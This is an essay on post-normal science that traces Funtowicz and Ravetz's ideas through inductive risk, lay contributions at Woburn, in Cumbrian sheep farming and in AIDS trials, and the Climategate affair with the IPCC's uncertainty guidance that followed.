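Later accounts have not settled the matter. Ravetz used the four conditions together in his 2016 interview. Funtowicz begins his online guide with all four, then defines the outer zone as the area where "either or both" attributes are high. The most workable reading is that the four conditions describe the hardest cases, while the axes cover a wider range of cases. But the argument for letting outsiders review the evidence holds only where the evidence is uncertain. Where a firm is hiding clear data, the remedy is disclosure, and ordinary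 reviewers may then be enough.

### What the diagram added to trans-science

Weinberg used the term "trans-science" for questions that science can state but not answer. The best-known example, which he described in 1972, is an experiment to find out whether a small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent, which would require about eight billion mice. The obstacle is practical, since anyone who had the mice could settle the question in the usual way.

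Funtowicz and Ravetz contrasted Weinberg's problems with problems such as sea-level rise. They thought Weinberg's problems differed from applied science only in scale or feasibility, and hardly differed from professional consultancy. Testing more mice would not help with sea-level rise, where people also disagree about what to save and what to give up, and some of the people affected are not yet born.

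This is a little unfair to Weinberg, who also counted some questions of value as trans-scientific, such as how to divide money between branches of science, and accepted that the public had a part in such debates. A reply in the comments under Funtowicz's guide, apparently his own, more generously calls post-normal science "a development" of trans-science. That seems the better description, because Weinberg identified questions that science cannot answer, and Funtowicz and Ravetz added an account of how people should judge evidence on them.

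### Four things to judge

They judge it by its quality, meaning how well the information fits its policy purpose. They name four things to assess: the process, the product, the person and the purpose. For the poisoned river, the process is the sampling and the chemistry. The product is the published figure, which may be an accurate yearly average and still be useless to someone worried about peaks. Judging the person means asking who employs the chemist and what the chemist stands to lose from an unwelcome result. The purpose may be to find out whether the water does harm, or to calm people down.

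The four do not matter equally in every kind of work. In core science, specialists mainly judge the process, since they can "read between the lines" of a research report. In applied science, users judge the product, and they can do this without following every step, much as a driver can judge a car. A consultant's client judges the service without any relevant expertise. Funtowicz and Ravetz present the extended peer community as the natural continuation of this widening of the group that judges quality.

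The people who do the research matter more when its process and product are both uncertain. A university researcher who advises on policy may have a reputation from pure research, speak with the authority of an independent consultant, and depend on a funder who treats them as an employee. Funtowicz and Ravetz point out that people can raise this conflict of interest without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

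Purposes get the least attention. The article contains no criteria for judging whether a purpose is good or bad, and the pedigree table that Dutch researchers later used has no column for purposes.

Funtowicz and Ravetz say explicitly that they argue for wider review because science needs it to be effective, not from a general wish for more democracy. People who live with an environmental problem notice its symptoms early and have more reason than anyone to test official reassurances, so they do referee-like work that might otherwise not get done. Their knowledge of local conditions helps to show which data are relevant. They also have extended facts, such as informal surveys and leaked official documents. Funtowicz and Ravetz answer the complaint that self-interest biases such people by saying that experts have biases too and notice them less.

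The argument from effectiveness is bolder than the democratic one because it fails if outsiders don't improve the evidence, whereas people can have a right to be heard even if they have nothing useful to contribute. The political purpose that Ravetz acknowledges fits badly with the 1993 disclaimer, unless politics was the motive for the argument and effectiveness was its justification. In that case, the claim of effectiveness still needs its own evidence, and the article gives only brief examples, such as the local residents who first noticed the pattern of Lyme disease.

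It also does not settle who may join the extended peer community. Funtowicz and Ravetz admit that some campaigners regard scientists as hired guns and that others will not listen to any evidence against their case, and they ask whether such people are legitimate members. They reply that traditional science has always had such people too, but that a shared commitment to integrity kept its work sound. They do not explain what would keep the work sound among strangers with conflicting interests, and they leave the maintenance of quality as a major task for the future.

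### Whether quality can do without truth

In *The worth of a songbird*, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1994) went further and suggested that people should stop thinking of science as delivering truth, and that quality should become its organising principle. In *Post-normal institutional identities*, Guimarães Pereira and Saltelli (2017) cite them as calling truth a distraction when people treat it as the goal of science.

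The obvious objection is that nobody can judge quality without some reference to truth. A flood map is fit for planning a town only if the water will go roughly where the map shows. If the purpose is to keep house prices up, a false map may serve better. Funtowicz and Ravetz can answer that purposes can be assessed too, and that this one is bad. But it is bad largely because buyers would end up believing something false.

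Ravetz tried to clear the matter up in two short essays. The first, on quality, appeared in 2010. It repeated his old argument that rules alone cannot secure good work, and called the maintenance of quality "very much a moral process". The second, in 2011, asked what could replace the ideal of Truth once scientists learn from experience that it is not a realistic goal. Curry drew attention to both essays in *Lisbon Workshop on Reconciliation. Part VII*, on her climate blog, where readers quoted and disputed them.

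One of Curry's readers, who signed himself David and said he had a doctorate in the philosophy of science, made the sharpest reply. He agreed that fundamental scientific theories usually turn out to be false. But he argued that the replaced theories were useful because they were approximately true, and that the possibility of any belief being wrong is no evidence against a particular one. He also thought Ravetz confused quality with importance, because researchers control how well they work, while the importance of the result depends on nature.

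David was right about the inference. Scientists' mistakes are a reason to give up certainty but not truth, since a mistake is a failure to get something right. Ravetz's real target seems to have been certainty. In a later symposium address, Ravetz described the received faith as the belief that science is a "truth-machine" that makes no errors and gives every problem exactly one correct answer. Someone who rejects that belief can still want a true answer to a question such as how much lead is in the water.

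The present position is milder than that of 1994. Kovacic and Funtowicz write that post-normal science "does not reject the idea of truth" but places it within a more modest conception of knowledge, in which people negotiate quality in context. According to a summary by ECDC, the European Union's disease-control agency, Funtowicz told a conference in 2025 that the pursuit of "absolute truth" gives way to fitness for purpose. Limiting the claim to "absolute" truth concedes most of what the critics wanted. Funtowicz and Ravetz also published a joint article that year in the journal *Ecological Economics*. Kovacic and Funtowicz cite it for the idea that the interdependence of facts and stakes helps explain the heightened tension between science and society, which is a political claim that doesn't require anyone to give up truth.

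Some people sympathetic to the idea do not welcome this moderation. Healy, also in the NUSAP collection, complained that Funtowicz and Ravetz still assumed that good outcomes depend on good facts. Healy wanted science to serve outcomes that society had already chosen. From outside the movement, the Polish sociologist Karpińska counts post-normal science among the cases of scholars building authority by imposing their own definition of science. She may be right, but her criticism would apply to almost anyone who proposes a standard.

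The question was still open in November 2026, when Carpintero (2026), in *Modelización posnormal y epistemología de la ignorancia*, used a questionnaire to ask Funtowicz and three like-minded researchers about the problem of relativism in model-building. The article concludes that modellers should make the study of ignorance central to their work, partly because it helps to avoid distortion, though it is hard to say what a distorted model would be unless there is something it distorts.

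A more defensible version of the thesis is that when reviewers cannot check a forecast against the outcome, the quality of the work behind it is still evidence about whether the forecast is true, just as an audit is evidence about a company's finances. The "validation" column of the pedigree table already works on this principle.

### The cost of being wrong

In 1953, the American philosopher Richard Rudner gave a different argument for why high stakes give values a role in science, one that doesn't give up truth. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that should depend on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, accepting that a drug is free of poison requires much stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false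 hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

A simple calculation makes the point precise. Let $p$ be the probability that a product is harmful, $C_m$ the cost of missing a real harm and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm. Withdrawing the product has the lower expected cost when $p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_f$, which is to say when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

The threshold is 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and one per cent if missing a harm is 99 times as bad as the other mistake. So a five per cent chance of harm is acceptable for the buckles but much too high for the drug.

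Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept anything, because they can report the five per cent and let somebody else choose the threshold. Rudner had foreseen this objection and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the claim that the figure is right.

Heather Douglas strengthened the answer in 2000 with the case of dioxin. Between 1978 and 1990, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who is unsure about a slide has to call it either cancerous, which protects the public, or harmless, which protects industry from needless rules. That choice affects the data before anyone calculates a probability. The pathologists could have partly solved the problem by listing the doubtful slides separately, but a large study involves too many such choices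 for any report to list. These choices presumably caused some of the swings in dioxin's reputation.

Funtowicz and Ravetz made much of this argument in 1993, though they do not cite Rudner. In applied science, people fix the acceptable rates of error in advance and then stop thinking about them. A professional has to weigh the errors, since a bad one could end a career. They say the burden of proof also reflects whose harm a society thinks matters more, as when it presumes a chemical safe until someone shows that it is dangerous, or the reverse. They place all this in the middle zone of their diagram, where a competent consultant can handle it.

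The formula also helps explain what changes further out on the diagram. Suppose a factory's neighbours think that missing a harm is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and its owners think the two are equally bad. The neighbours want the chemical withdrawn if the probability of harm is above one per cent, while the owners want it withdrawn only above 50 per cent. At any probability in between, they will disagree about what to do even if they agree on the evidence. Without changing anyone's values, research can end the disagreement only by moving the probability out of that range. When nobody can defend any figure, research cannot do even that, and the issue is fully post-normal.

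Douglas limited what values may do. They can help decide how much evidence is enough, but they may not replace evidence, so wanting a chemical to be safe is never a reason to believe that it is. The 1993 article, which describes values as "hard" and facts as "soft", sets no such limit. Inductive risk also supports a narrower kind of participation. The neighbours have a claim to be heard on how bad it would be to miss a harm, because they would suffer it, but that does not mean they can help interpret the slides.

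## 1980s to 2020s: what patients, farmers and residents added to expert work

Funtowicz and Ravetz's case for wider review depends on whether people without credentials have ever improved the evidence, by checking official claims or by supplying "extended facts" such as local knowledge and anecdotes. The best-known examples come from an American factory town, sheep farms in northern England and the early AIDS epidemic.

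### Leukaemia in Woburn

In 1972 doctors diagnosed leukaemia in the three-year-old son of Anne Anderson, who lived in Woburn, Massachusetts. Anderson kept meeting other parents of children with leukaemia at church and in the grocery store, and she suspected the town's reddish, foul-smelling water. According to the Harvard School of Public Health's *A mother's crusade for clean water* (2013), at first only her mother and her best friend believed her, and neighbours worried about their house prices.

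In 1979 the state closed two of the town's wells after finding industrial solvents in them. That October Anderson's minister, Bruce Young, told the mayor and the press about ten childhood leukaemia cases in one part of town. A Boston specialist in children's blood diseases also reported six patients from the same six blocks to the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency.

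CDC's *Cancer in Woburn, Massachusetts* (1981) confirmed the excess. The investigators drew partly on Young's information and checked each diagnosis against medical records. They counted 12 cases between 1969 and 1979, compared with the 5.3 predicted from national rates. Six of the children lived in a single census tract, where 0.8 cases were expected. The investigators could not link the cases to any pollutant because they had too little data on people's exposure.

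An excess like this does not prove a local cause. CDC estimated a 0.0058 probability that an excess at least this large would arise by chance, so about six in every thousand similar towns would have one without any local cause. Parents in those towns would notice it just as Anderson did. Woburn also had contaminated wells, but someone still had to find out whether the sick children had received more of the water than other children.

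Two Harvard statisticians, Marvin Zelen and Stephen Lagakos, investigated this with Anderson and a few local volunteers, who helped to plan the study and telephone households. They gathered data on 3,257 homes. The 15 children who had leukaemia between 1969 and 1983 had received, on average, twice as much water from the two wells as the average household. Lagakos, Wessen and Zelen (1986), in *An Analysis of Contaminated Well Water and Health Effects in Woburn*, also reported an association between the well water and deaths around the time of birth. Using volunteers with a stake in the answer was risky, because an interviewer who suspects the water may draw out more complaints from people who drank it. This risk is smaller for leukaemia than for rashes or headaches.

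The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Woburn Childhood Leukemia Follow-up Study* (1997) compared 21 children who had leukaemia with other Woburn children, two for each case, and used a model of the water system to estimate how much well water had reached each home. For exposure during the mother's pregnancy, the odds ratio was 8.33 (1 would mean no difference between the groups). But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 94.67, so the data were compatible with anything from a slight protective effect to a ninetyfold increase. The risk rose with the amount of water, and that trend was statistically significant. Having been breast-fed also had a statistically significant association with leukaemia, which the department could not explain. Outside reviewers thought the draft's conclusions might be too strong for so few cases. Costas, Knorr and Condon later published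 the association with exposure in pregnancy in a journal article, *A case control study of childhood leukemia in Woburn, Massachusetts* (2002).

The residents noticed the pattern and proposed a plausible cause years before any agency looked. But they needed national rates to show that the number of cases was abnormal, and a model of the pipes to estimate exposure. The sociologist Phil Brown called their work "popular epidemiology", as Discover's *The Lifesaving Work of the Man Behind "A Civil Action"* recounts. Brown's *Popular epidemiology and toxic waste contamination* examines how residents and professionals differ over what counts as good data and what level of statistical significance to require. Rudner's argument about the consequences of errors explains part of that difference, since a parent whose child drinks the water has reason to act on weaker evidence than a journal would accept.

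### Sheep farming after Chernobyl

In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. Officials first said that the effects would be negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and expected the ban to last three weeks.

Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains the reasoning. A lamb loses half its caesium about every 12 days, so in 21 days its level falls by a factor of

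$$2^{21/12} \approx 3.4 .$$

The legal limit was 1,000 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram of meat, so any lamb that started below about 3,400 would pass after three weeks. Samples from Cumbria in May had shown 1,500. The calculation was sound if the lambs took in no more caesium. Scientists assumed the soil would bind the caesium, as lowland clay does. But in the acid peat of the hills it stayed mobile and passed through the grass back into the lambs, and the last restrictions ended 26 years later.

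The farmers did not identify this mistake. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, the sociologist Brian Wynne reports that ecologists he interviewed afterwards said they had known about the problem and told the government, but that an advisory system dominated by a physics-based outlook had ignored them. If they were right, listening to a wider range of specialists would have been enough to avoid the most expensive error of the affair. Wynne treated the question as unsettled and left it for further research.

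The farmers did know about sheep. Officials advised them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but there was so little of it that, one farmer said, the flock would have reduced it to "a desert in days". Another official expected the sheep to eat straw. Scientists also fenced sheep into plots spread with different amounts of bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium, to test whether it would help. The farmers objected that sheep used to roaming the open fells would lose condition behind a fence and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. Wynne's account relies heavily on interviews with the farmers, who had an interest in remembering that they were right, but the trial's failure is a fairly solid fact.

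Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nearby nuclear complex where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread contamination that the authorities played down. Scientists answered by measuring the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134. Caesium-134 decays much faster, so the ratio was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. The measurements pointed to Chernobyl. Officials later conceded that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had overstated Sellafield's part, but they were right to distrust the flat assurance that it had none. They had judged those making the claim by their record, which is what Funtowicz and Ravetz meant by assessing persons as well as products.

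Relations improved locally. Farmers helped the teams that measured their sheep, discussed the readings with them and came to trust scientists from a nearby research institute who spoke openly about uncertainty. But consultation did little to end the restrictions. In 1997 radiation experts met farmers, unions, landowners and conservation bodies to discuss alternatives, including dosing sheep with a compound that reduces caesium uptake. Farmers or other participants rejected many of the alternatives, and the restrictions stayed. Nisbet, who co-wrote the report on those talks, thinks the process worked well because it led to a robust decision.

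The decisive change was international guidance, issued in 2007 and 2009, to judge safety by the radiation dose people receive. New measurements put the average dose for the people most exposed through eating the lamb at less than 0.09 millisieverts a year, compared with a reference level of 1. The government lifted the controls in 2012. Farmers had long asked why the restrictions continued, but they could not tell from their knowledge of sheep what dose people would receive from eating the lamb.

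### AIDS patients and the design of drug trials

American AIDS activists went further into the science than the farmers did. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS often joined a clinical trial because it was the only way to get a promising drug. Researchers wanted "clean" data, so they excluded patients who had taken certain other medicines or whose laboratory results fell outside a set range. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how Terry Sutton wanted a drug that might save his sight, but the trial excluded him because he had already tried another drug for the same condition.

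Activists knew what such rules made patients do. Some lied to get into trials, and others secretly took additional drugs once they were in. A simple example shows the damage. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 20 to 10 per cent, and 30 per cent of the comparison group obtain it secretly. Deaths in that group fall to

$$0.7 \times 20\% + 0.3 \times 10\% = 17\% ,$$

so the visible benefit shrinks from ten percentage points to seven. Researchers would then need roughly twice as many patients to detect it with the same confidence. Strict rules that patients evade can therefore produce worse data than looser rules that they follow.

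To make this case, the activists had to learn the science. Mark Harrington, a writer who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he did not understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members of the protest group ACT UP. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first lecture to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but that Harrington later became an important contributor. The activists also found allies in a dispute that specialists had already begun. Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which seek uniform patients and unambiguous results, from "pragmatic" trials, which resemble ordinary medical practice. The activists supported the pragmatic approach.

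The activists also had power, because researchers needed volunteers who would enrol and follow the rules, and ACT UP could bring more than a thousand demonstrators to a federal agency. Trials began to admit a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines, and activists gained voting seats on the committees that oversaw AIDS drug research. This changed how researchers produced evidence, but it does not show that the new trials gave better answers. Some leading activists later moved back towards stricter trials because they wanted firm data on whether the drugs worked. In *Impure Science*, Epstein (1996) calls this a history "in which no party has had all the answers".

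The activists who influenced trial design had become experts themselves. One study of ACT UP in New York described a division between "lay expert" and "lay lay" members. The case supports opening review to people without degrees if they are willing to read a great deal, but it gives less support to the idea that having a stake is enough to qualify someone as a reviewer.

### Why the famous cases mislead

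These cases are famous partly because the outsiders were right about something important. Woburn became the subject of a book and a film, *A Civil Action*, but towns whose suspected disease clusters turn out to be chance seldom get that attention. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* observes that "case after case" had favoured local knowledge over expert accounts, and that researchers often used such cases to study public discontent with experts. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical book review in Times Higher Education, made a related complaint about research that starts by interviewing residents after a local problem has arisen. Such studies can show how outsiders come to be right, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

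Lyme disease is one of Funtowicz and Ravetz's success stories, but it also provides a less encouraging example. Epstein reports that in 1992 the organisers of an international Lyme conference reinstated several talks they had rejected, after patient groups demanded it. One member of the programme committee said nobody had consulted him. The rejected talks may have been better than the organisers thought, but by giving way to pressure the organisers stopped checking quality.

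Reviews of many cases reduce the problem but do not remove it. In 2002 Thomas Beierle, an American policy researcher, coded 239 published case studies of stakeholder involvement in environmental decisions. Most contained evidence that participants had improved on the status quo and added information, ideas or analysis. More intensive processes, especially those that sought consensus, tended to score higher. Beierle's coders had only what the original writers chose to report, and few of those writers could say what experts would have decided alone.

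A panel of the US National Research Council reviewed the wider literature in 2008, including Beierle's work, and concluded that public participation, when done well, improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions. The panel spelled out good practice, such as a clear purpose, adequate funding and openness about uncertainty, so its conclusion is not simply true by definition. It also warned that badly run participation can do harm.

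Jens Newig and colleagues published the largest of these studies in 2023, a meta-analysis of 305 cases from 22 Western democracies. Coders scored how participation worked in each case and how strongly the resulting decision protected the environment. Protection tended to be stronger where communication was intensive and participants had real influence. But a decision can protect the environment and still rest on poor evidence. The correlation may also arise because agencies share power more readily where environmental protection is already popular. Of the three studies, Beierle's comes closest to testing whether outsiders improve evidence, but it relies on the judgment of people who thought the cases were worth writing up.

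### First-hand experience and events without precedent

In the successful cases, the outsiders had direct experience of what was in dispute. Anderson met the families, the farmers handled the sheep, and people with AIDS knew what patients did when a trial's rules kept them from getting a drug. Long Covid patients later reported symptoms that were missing from official accounts, and users of AI systems can likewise describe harm they have suffered.

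First-hand experience is better evidence of what happened than of why. A patient knows better than any doctor whether the pain has gone, but cannot tell from that alone whether the remedy removed it or it would have gone anyway. Funtowicz and Ravetz suggested in 1993 that complementary medicine could be a "type-case" for post-normal science, and noted that it was steadily growing. Its popularity doesn't show that its remedies work either, and trials use comparison groups to test whether they do.

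Experience can also support a forecast. The farmers predicted that the bentonite trial would fail because they knew what happened to hill sheep behind a fence. Nobody has comparable experience of an AI system causing a catastrophe on the scale that some researchers fear. An electrical engineer may know how long a power grid can run without its computers, which would help to check one step in a forecast of such a catastrophe, but not the whole forecast.

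## 1999 to 2012: climate science, the leaked emails and the outside auditors

Nobody has first-hand experience of the climate of 2100 either. The dispute over global warming depends largely on thermometer records, tree rings and computer models, which anyone with the data and enough mathematics can work on. The outsiders who began to check climate science in the 2000s therefore resembled the AIDS activists more than the sheep farmers.

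### Limited models and firm advice

The sociologist Dennis Bray and the climate researcher Hans von Storch were the first to examine climate science as post-normal, according to Klimazwiebel (2013), a blog that von Storch helped to run. They mailed a questionnaire to 1,000 scientists in Germany, the United States and Canada, and about 40 per cent replied. In *Climate science*, Bray and von Storch (1999) report that almost all respondents thought the models had limited skill. They also report that respondents agreed that nobody could yet specify the harm, but that enough was known to justify starting to cut emissions. Bray and von Storch called this an incompatibility and concluded that the scientists' advice was partly a "normative judgment".

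The two positions are more compatible than they look. By Rudner's argument, someone who thinks ignoring a real danger is much worse than cutting emissions needlessly can favour cuts and still honestly call the models limited. The survey suggests that values entered the advice, but it doesn't show that the scientists were inconsistent.

In 2001 Tuomo Saloranta argued that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) already worked in a partly post-normal way. The IPCC is the UN body whose volunteer scientists assess the published research every six or seven years. Governments and anyone who declares relevant expertise can comment on its drafts, and the authors have to answer each comment in writing. From 2000 the IPCC also gave authors a common vocabulary for uncertainty, though they did not use it uniformly. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010) notes that for the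 2007 assessment, the physical science group mostly stated likelihoods, while the impacts group mixed statements of likelihood and confidence.

Mike Hulme, a climate scientist at the University of East Anglia in England, wrote in a 2007 article that post-normal disputes are as often about who gets funded, who judges quality and who influences policy as about the facts. *Post-Normal Climate Science* (Krauss, Schäfer and von Storch, 2012), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Nature and Culture*, quotes the article. The most famous example of such a dispute arose at Hulme's own university in 2009.

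### The hockey stick

In 1998 and 1999 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes used tree rings, ice cores and other proxies to estimate the Northern Hemisphere's temperature over the past thousand years. Their curve sloped gently down for nine centuries and rose sharply in the twentieth, so people called it the "hockey stick". The IPCC displayed it prominently in 2001. Steve McIntyre, a retired Canadian mining consultant with a degree in mathematics, was suspicious of the curve, and he and the economist Ross McKitrick began to check the calculations.

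McIntyre and McKitrick's best criticism concerned principal component analysis, a technique that finds the patterns behind most of the variation in a large data set. Analysts normally measure how far each series departs from its own average over its full length. Mann's group measured departures from the average for 1902 to 1980. Suppose a tree-ring series runs level from 1400 to 1901 and one unit higher from 1902 to 1980. Its squared departures add up to about 68 when measured from its full average, but 502 when measured from the later average. A series of this shape therefore counts more than seven times as heavily as it should. McIntyre and McKitrick showed that the procedure often produced a hockey stick even from random numbers.

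In 2006 a panel of the US National Research Council agreed that the procedure was biased but found that the bias had little effect on the final curve. The panel had high confidence that the late twentieth century was the warmest period in 400 years, and called the claim about the whole millennium "plausible". The two outsiders had found a real mistake that the referees at *Nature* had missed, although it mattered much less than they thought. Later reconstructions, with more data and other methods, show the same general shape.

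McIntyre started a blog, *Climate Audit*, in 2005, and other engineers, programmers and statisticians gathered there and on similar sites. Sharman identified 171 sceptical blogs in *Mapping the climate sceptical blogosphere* (2013) and found that the three most central covered mainly the science and the conduct of scientists, rather than policy. These bloggers were doing something like peer review, at least in their choice of subject.

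### Requests for data and the release of November 2009

The Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia and the UK's Met Office produced one of the three main records of global temperature. In 2005 the unit's director, Phil Jones, refused to send the station data to Warwick Hughes, an Australian sceptic, and asked why he should share 25 years of work with someone who only wanted to find something wrong with it. Referees are supposed to look for errors in this way. Jones also had a better reason to refuse, because some national weather services had supplied their data on condition that the unit did not pass it on.

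British freedom-of-information law came into force in January 2005, and the critics began to use it. In July 2009 McIntyre encouraged his readers to ask for the confidentiality agreements, a few countries at a time, and about 60 requests reached the university within a week. This was a serious burden for a small research unit. But the requests were legal, and the university might have avoided most of them by publishing what it could years earlier.

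On 17 November 2009, three weeks before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, an unknown person posted many of the unit's files online. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, counts 1,073 emails among them, spanning 13 years. Bloggers accused the scientists of manipulating data, obstructing requests and corrupting peer review. The police later concluded that someone had broken in from outside, but never identified a culprit.

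In the most quoted email, from 1999, Jones described using a "trick" to "hide the decline" in a graph for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization brochure. Jones used "trick" to mean a neat technique. The decline was in the density of tree rings from the far north. Their density had followed local temperatures until about 1960, but then suggested cooling while temperatures rose. Jones cut that series off at 1960 and continued the line with thermometer readings.

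Tree-ring specialists had discussed this divergence in *Nature* in 1998, but the brochure gave its readers no way of knowing about it. The divergence matters scientifically because if tree rings failed to register recent warmth, they may have missed warm spells in the Middle Ages as well. During the IPCC's review of its 2007 assessment, McIntyre had asked it to show one of these series to its end and then deal with the problem. The IPCC replied that showing it would be inappropriate, and discussed the divergence in the text.

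In another email, from 2004, Jones promised to keep two papers out of the next IPCC assessment, even if that meant redefining the peer-reviewed literature. The assessment cited both. Kevin Trenberth, an American climate scientist, wrote in 2009 that it was a "travesty" that scientists could not account for the recent lack of warming. He was complaining that instruments tracked the flow of heat through the oceans and atmosphere too poorly to show where the energy had gone.

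The hardest email to excuse is from May 2008, when Jones asked colleagues to delete their emails about the IPCC assessment after a critic had formally requested correspondence about it.

### What the inquiries found

Several bodies investigated, and they agreed to a surprising extent:

| Inquiry | On the science | On openness |
|---|---|---|
| House of Commons science committee, March 2010 | No reason to doubt Jones's scientific reputation or the consensus on warming | The university supported a culture of resisting requests; climate scientists should publish raw data and code |
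| Panel under Lord Oxburgh, April 2010 | No deliberate malpractice in 11 of the unit's papers, but surprisingly little help from professional statisticians | Disorganised records |
| Review under Sir Muir Russell, July 2010 | Rigour and honesty "not in doubt"; the 1999 graph was misleading | A consistent failure to be properly open |
| Pennsylvania State University, on Mann, 2010 | No misconduct | Careless sharing of colleagues' unpublished manuscripts |
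| UK Information Commissioner, 2010 and 2011 | Outside its remit | The university mishandled requests and had to release station data |

Muir Russell's team also downloaded temperature records from public sources, wrote its own program in about two days, and got a curve very similar to the unit's. This was awkward for both sides, because the critics could have done the same years earlier and the university had been withholding data that was unlikely to embarrass it.

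The inquiries had weaknesses. Oxburgh's report ran to about five pages, and the university had helped to choose the papers. Muir Russell did not establish whether anyone had deleted emails to evade a request, which the Commons committee complained about in January 2011. The Information Commissioner's office could not prosecute because the time limit had passed. All this explains why critics felt that nobody had listened to their complaint about openness, but it gives no reason to doubt the thermometer record.

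Defenders of the scientists saw the affair as harassment. John Q (2010), in *Climategate revisited*, compared it with Watergate, a burglary within a larger campaign against political opponents, and declared the main charges false before any of the British inquiries had reported. He turned out to be right about the fabrication charges but too generous about the handling of requests, because even a hostile, organised campaign can be entitled to what it asks for.

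### The climate panel's own review

That winter the IPCC was also criticised for its 2007 assessment, which had wrongly stated that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date came from a campaign group's report, which had taken it from a magazine interview. When an Indian government paper doubted that the glaciers were melting so fast, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". Reviewers had queried the passage in draft, but the IPCC did not follow up on their comments, and opening a draft to thousands of readers achieves little if nobody has to act on good objections.

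The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council's twelve-member committee interviewed experts and posted an online questionnaire for the public. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) called for more openness about how the IPCC chooses its authors and evidence, and for more consistent treatment of uncertainty. PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) points out that the committee reviewed procedures, not scientific conclusions.

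Within months, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out two scales in the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Likelihood expresses probability in words, with "likely" meaning at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90, and "virtually certain" at least 99. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and is explicitly not a probability. It depends on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and on the agreement about it (low, medium or high).

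This closely resembles NUSAP. Likelihood corresponds to the spread, confidence to the assessment, and the two judgments used to determine confidence to a short pedigree. The 2013 assessment applied both scales to the period the hockey stick had made famous. It called 1983 to 2012 "likely" the warmest 30 years of the last 1,400 in the Northern Hemisphere, with "medium confidence". "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and "medium confidence" means that this figure should not be relied on too heavily.

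The guidance also sensibly bars authors from using "about as likely as not", which means a probability of 33 to 66 per cent, to say that they have no idea. If scientists understand a process poorly or cannot measure it, the authors should give no confidence level and only describe the evidence and agreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that authors write down their own judgments before discussing them. However, agreement raises the confidence level, a weakness the scale shares with the early pedigree matrix.

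Some contributors to the 2012 special issue wanted the IPCC to go further. According to Krauss and colleagues' summary of her article, Silke Beck argued that the IPCC treated public trust as a technical problem when it should have opened its assessments to wider kinds of review. Jeroen van der Sluijs, who led the Dutch work on paint and energy, objected that the IPCC settled disagreements before it spoke to governments, and wanted it to report dissent and ignorance openly. The guidance allows for this, since a low agreement score shows that experts differ, but the score does not show what the minority thinks or why.

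### Ravetz on a sceptical blog

Two weeks after the release, Hulme and Ravetz published an essay on the BBC's website demanding that scientific claims about matters such as climate change face "the scrutiny of an extended community of citizens" (quoted in Science and Values, *Science and Public Trust*, 2010). On 9 February 2010 Ravetz took the argument to *Watts Up With That*, a popular sceptical blog run by Anthony Watts, a former television weather presenter.

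Ravetz said the root cause of the affair was "scientists constrained to attempt to do normal science in a post-normal situation", in a passage that Gigomole's *Climatology* (2010) reprints. In his account, they had treated the planet "like a textbook exercise" and then had to defend more certainty than they had. He called the emails alone "a very minor scandal", which became a catastrophe because critics already had years of material on their blogs.

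He then described the bloggers as an extended peer community. He thought experts should do the detailed technical work, but people "with much broader expertise" could check its quality, and everyone affected by a policy should have a full say in how to define the problem and who works on it. Such people had once needed pressure groups and alarming news stories to get attention, but he wrote that they now had a technology of their own. Curry (2010), in *Extended peer community*, quotes his comparison with open-source software, which volunteers improve in their spare time. His best evidence was the hockey stick graph, and Curry (2011), in *Politics of climate expertise*, quotes his remark that its most effective critics were "a University-employed economist and a computer expert".

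The comparison with software is flawed because a programmer who submits a bad correction usually finds out when the program crashes or fails a test, whereas a commenter who misreads a graph may be praised for it. Klimazwiebel (2010) made this complaint a month later, describing blogs on which scientists turned their followers into a mob and "the applause of the audience is the new peer-review". The readers of *Watts Up With That* also did not represent everyone affected by climate policy. They had chosen to read the blog, they read mostly in English, and few of them probably lived in places such as the coast of Bangladesh.

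Ravetz also started with a mistake about the science. The essay, which Garth (2010) excerpted the next day in *Climategate*, wrongly claimed that the theory of carbon-based warming "effectively needs hockey-stick behaviour in all indicators" of temperature. Long before anyone drew the hockey stick, scientists had calculated that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and that calculation would hold even if the medieval climate had been quite warm. If anything, large natural swings in the past might mean that the climate is more sensitive to disturbance.

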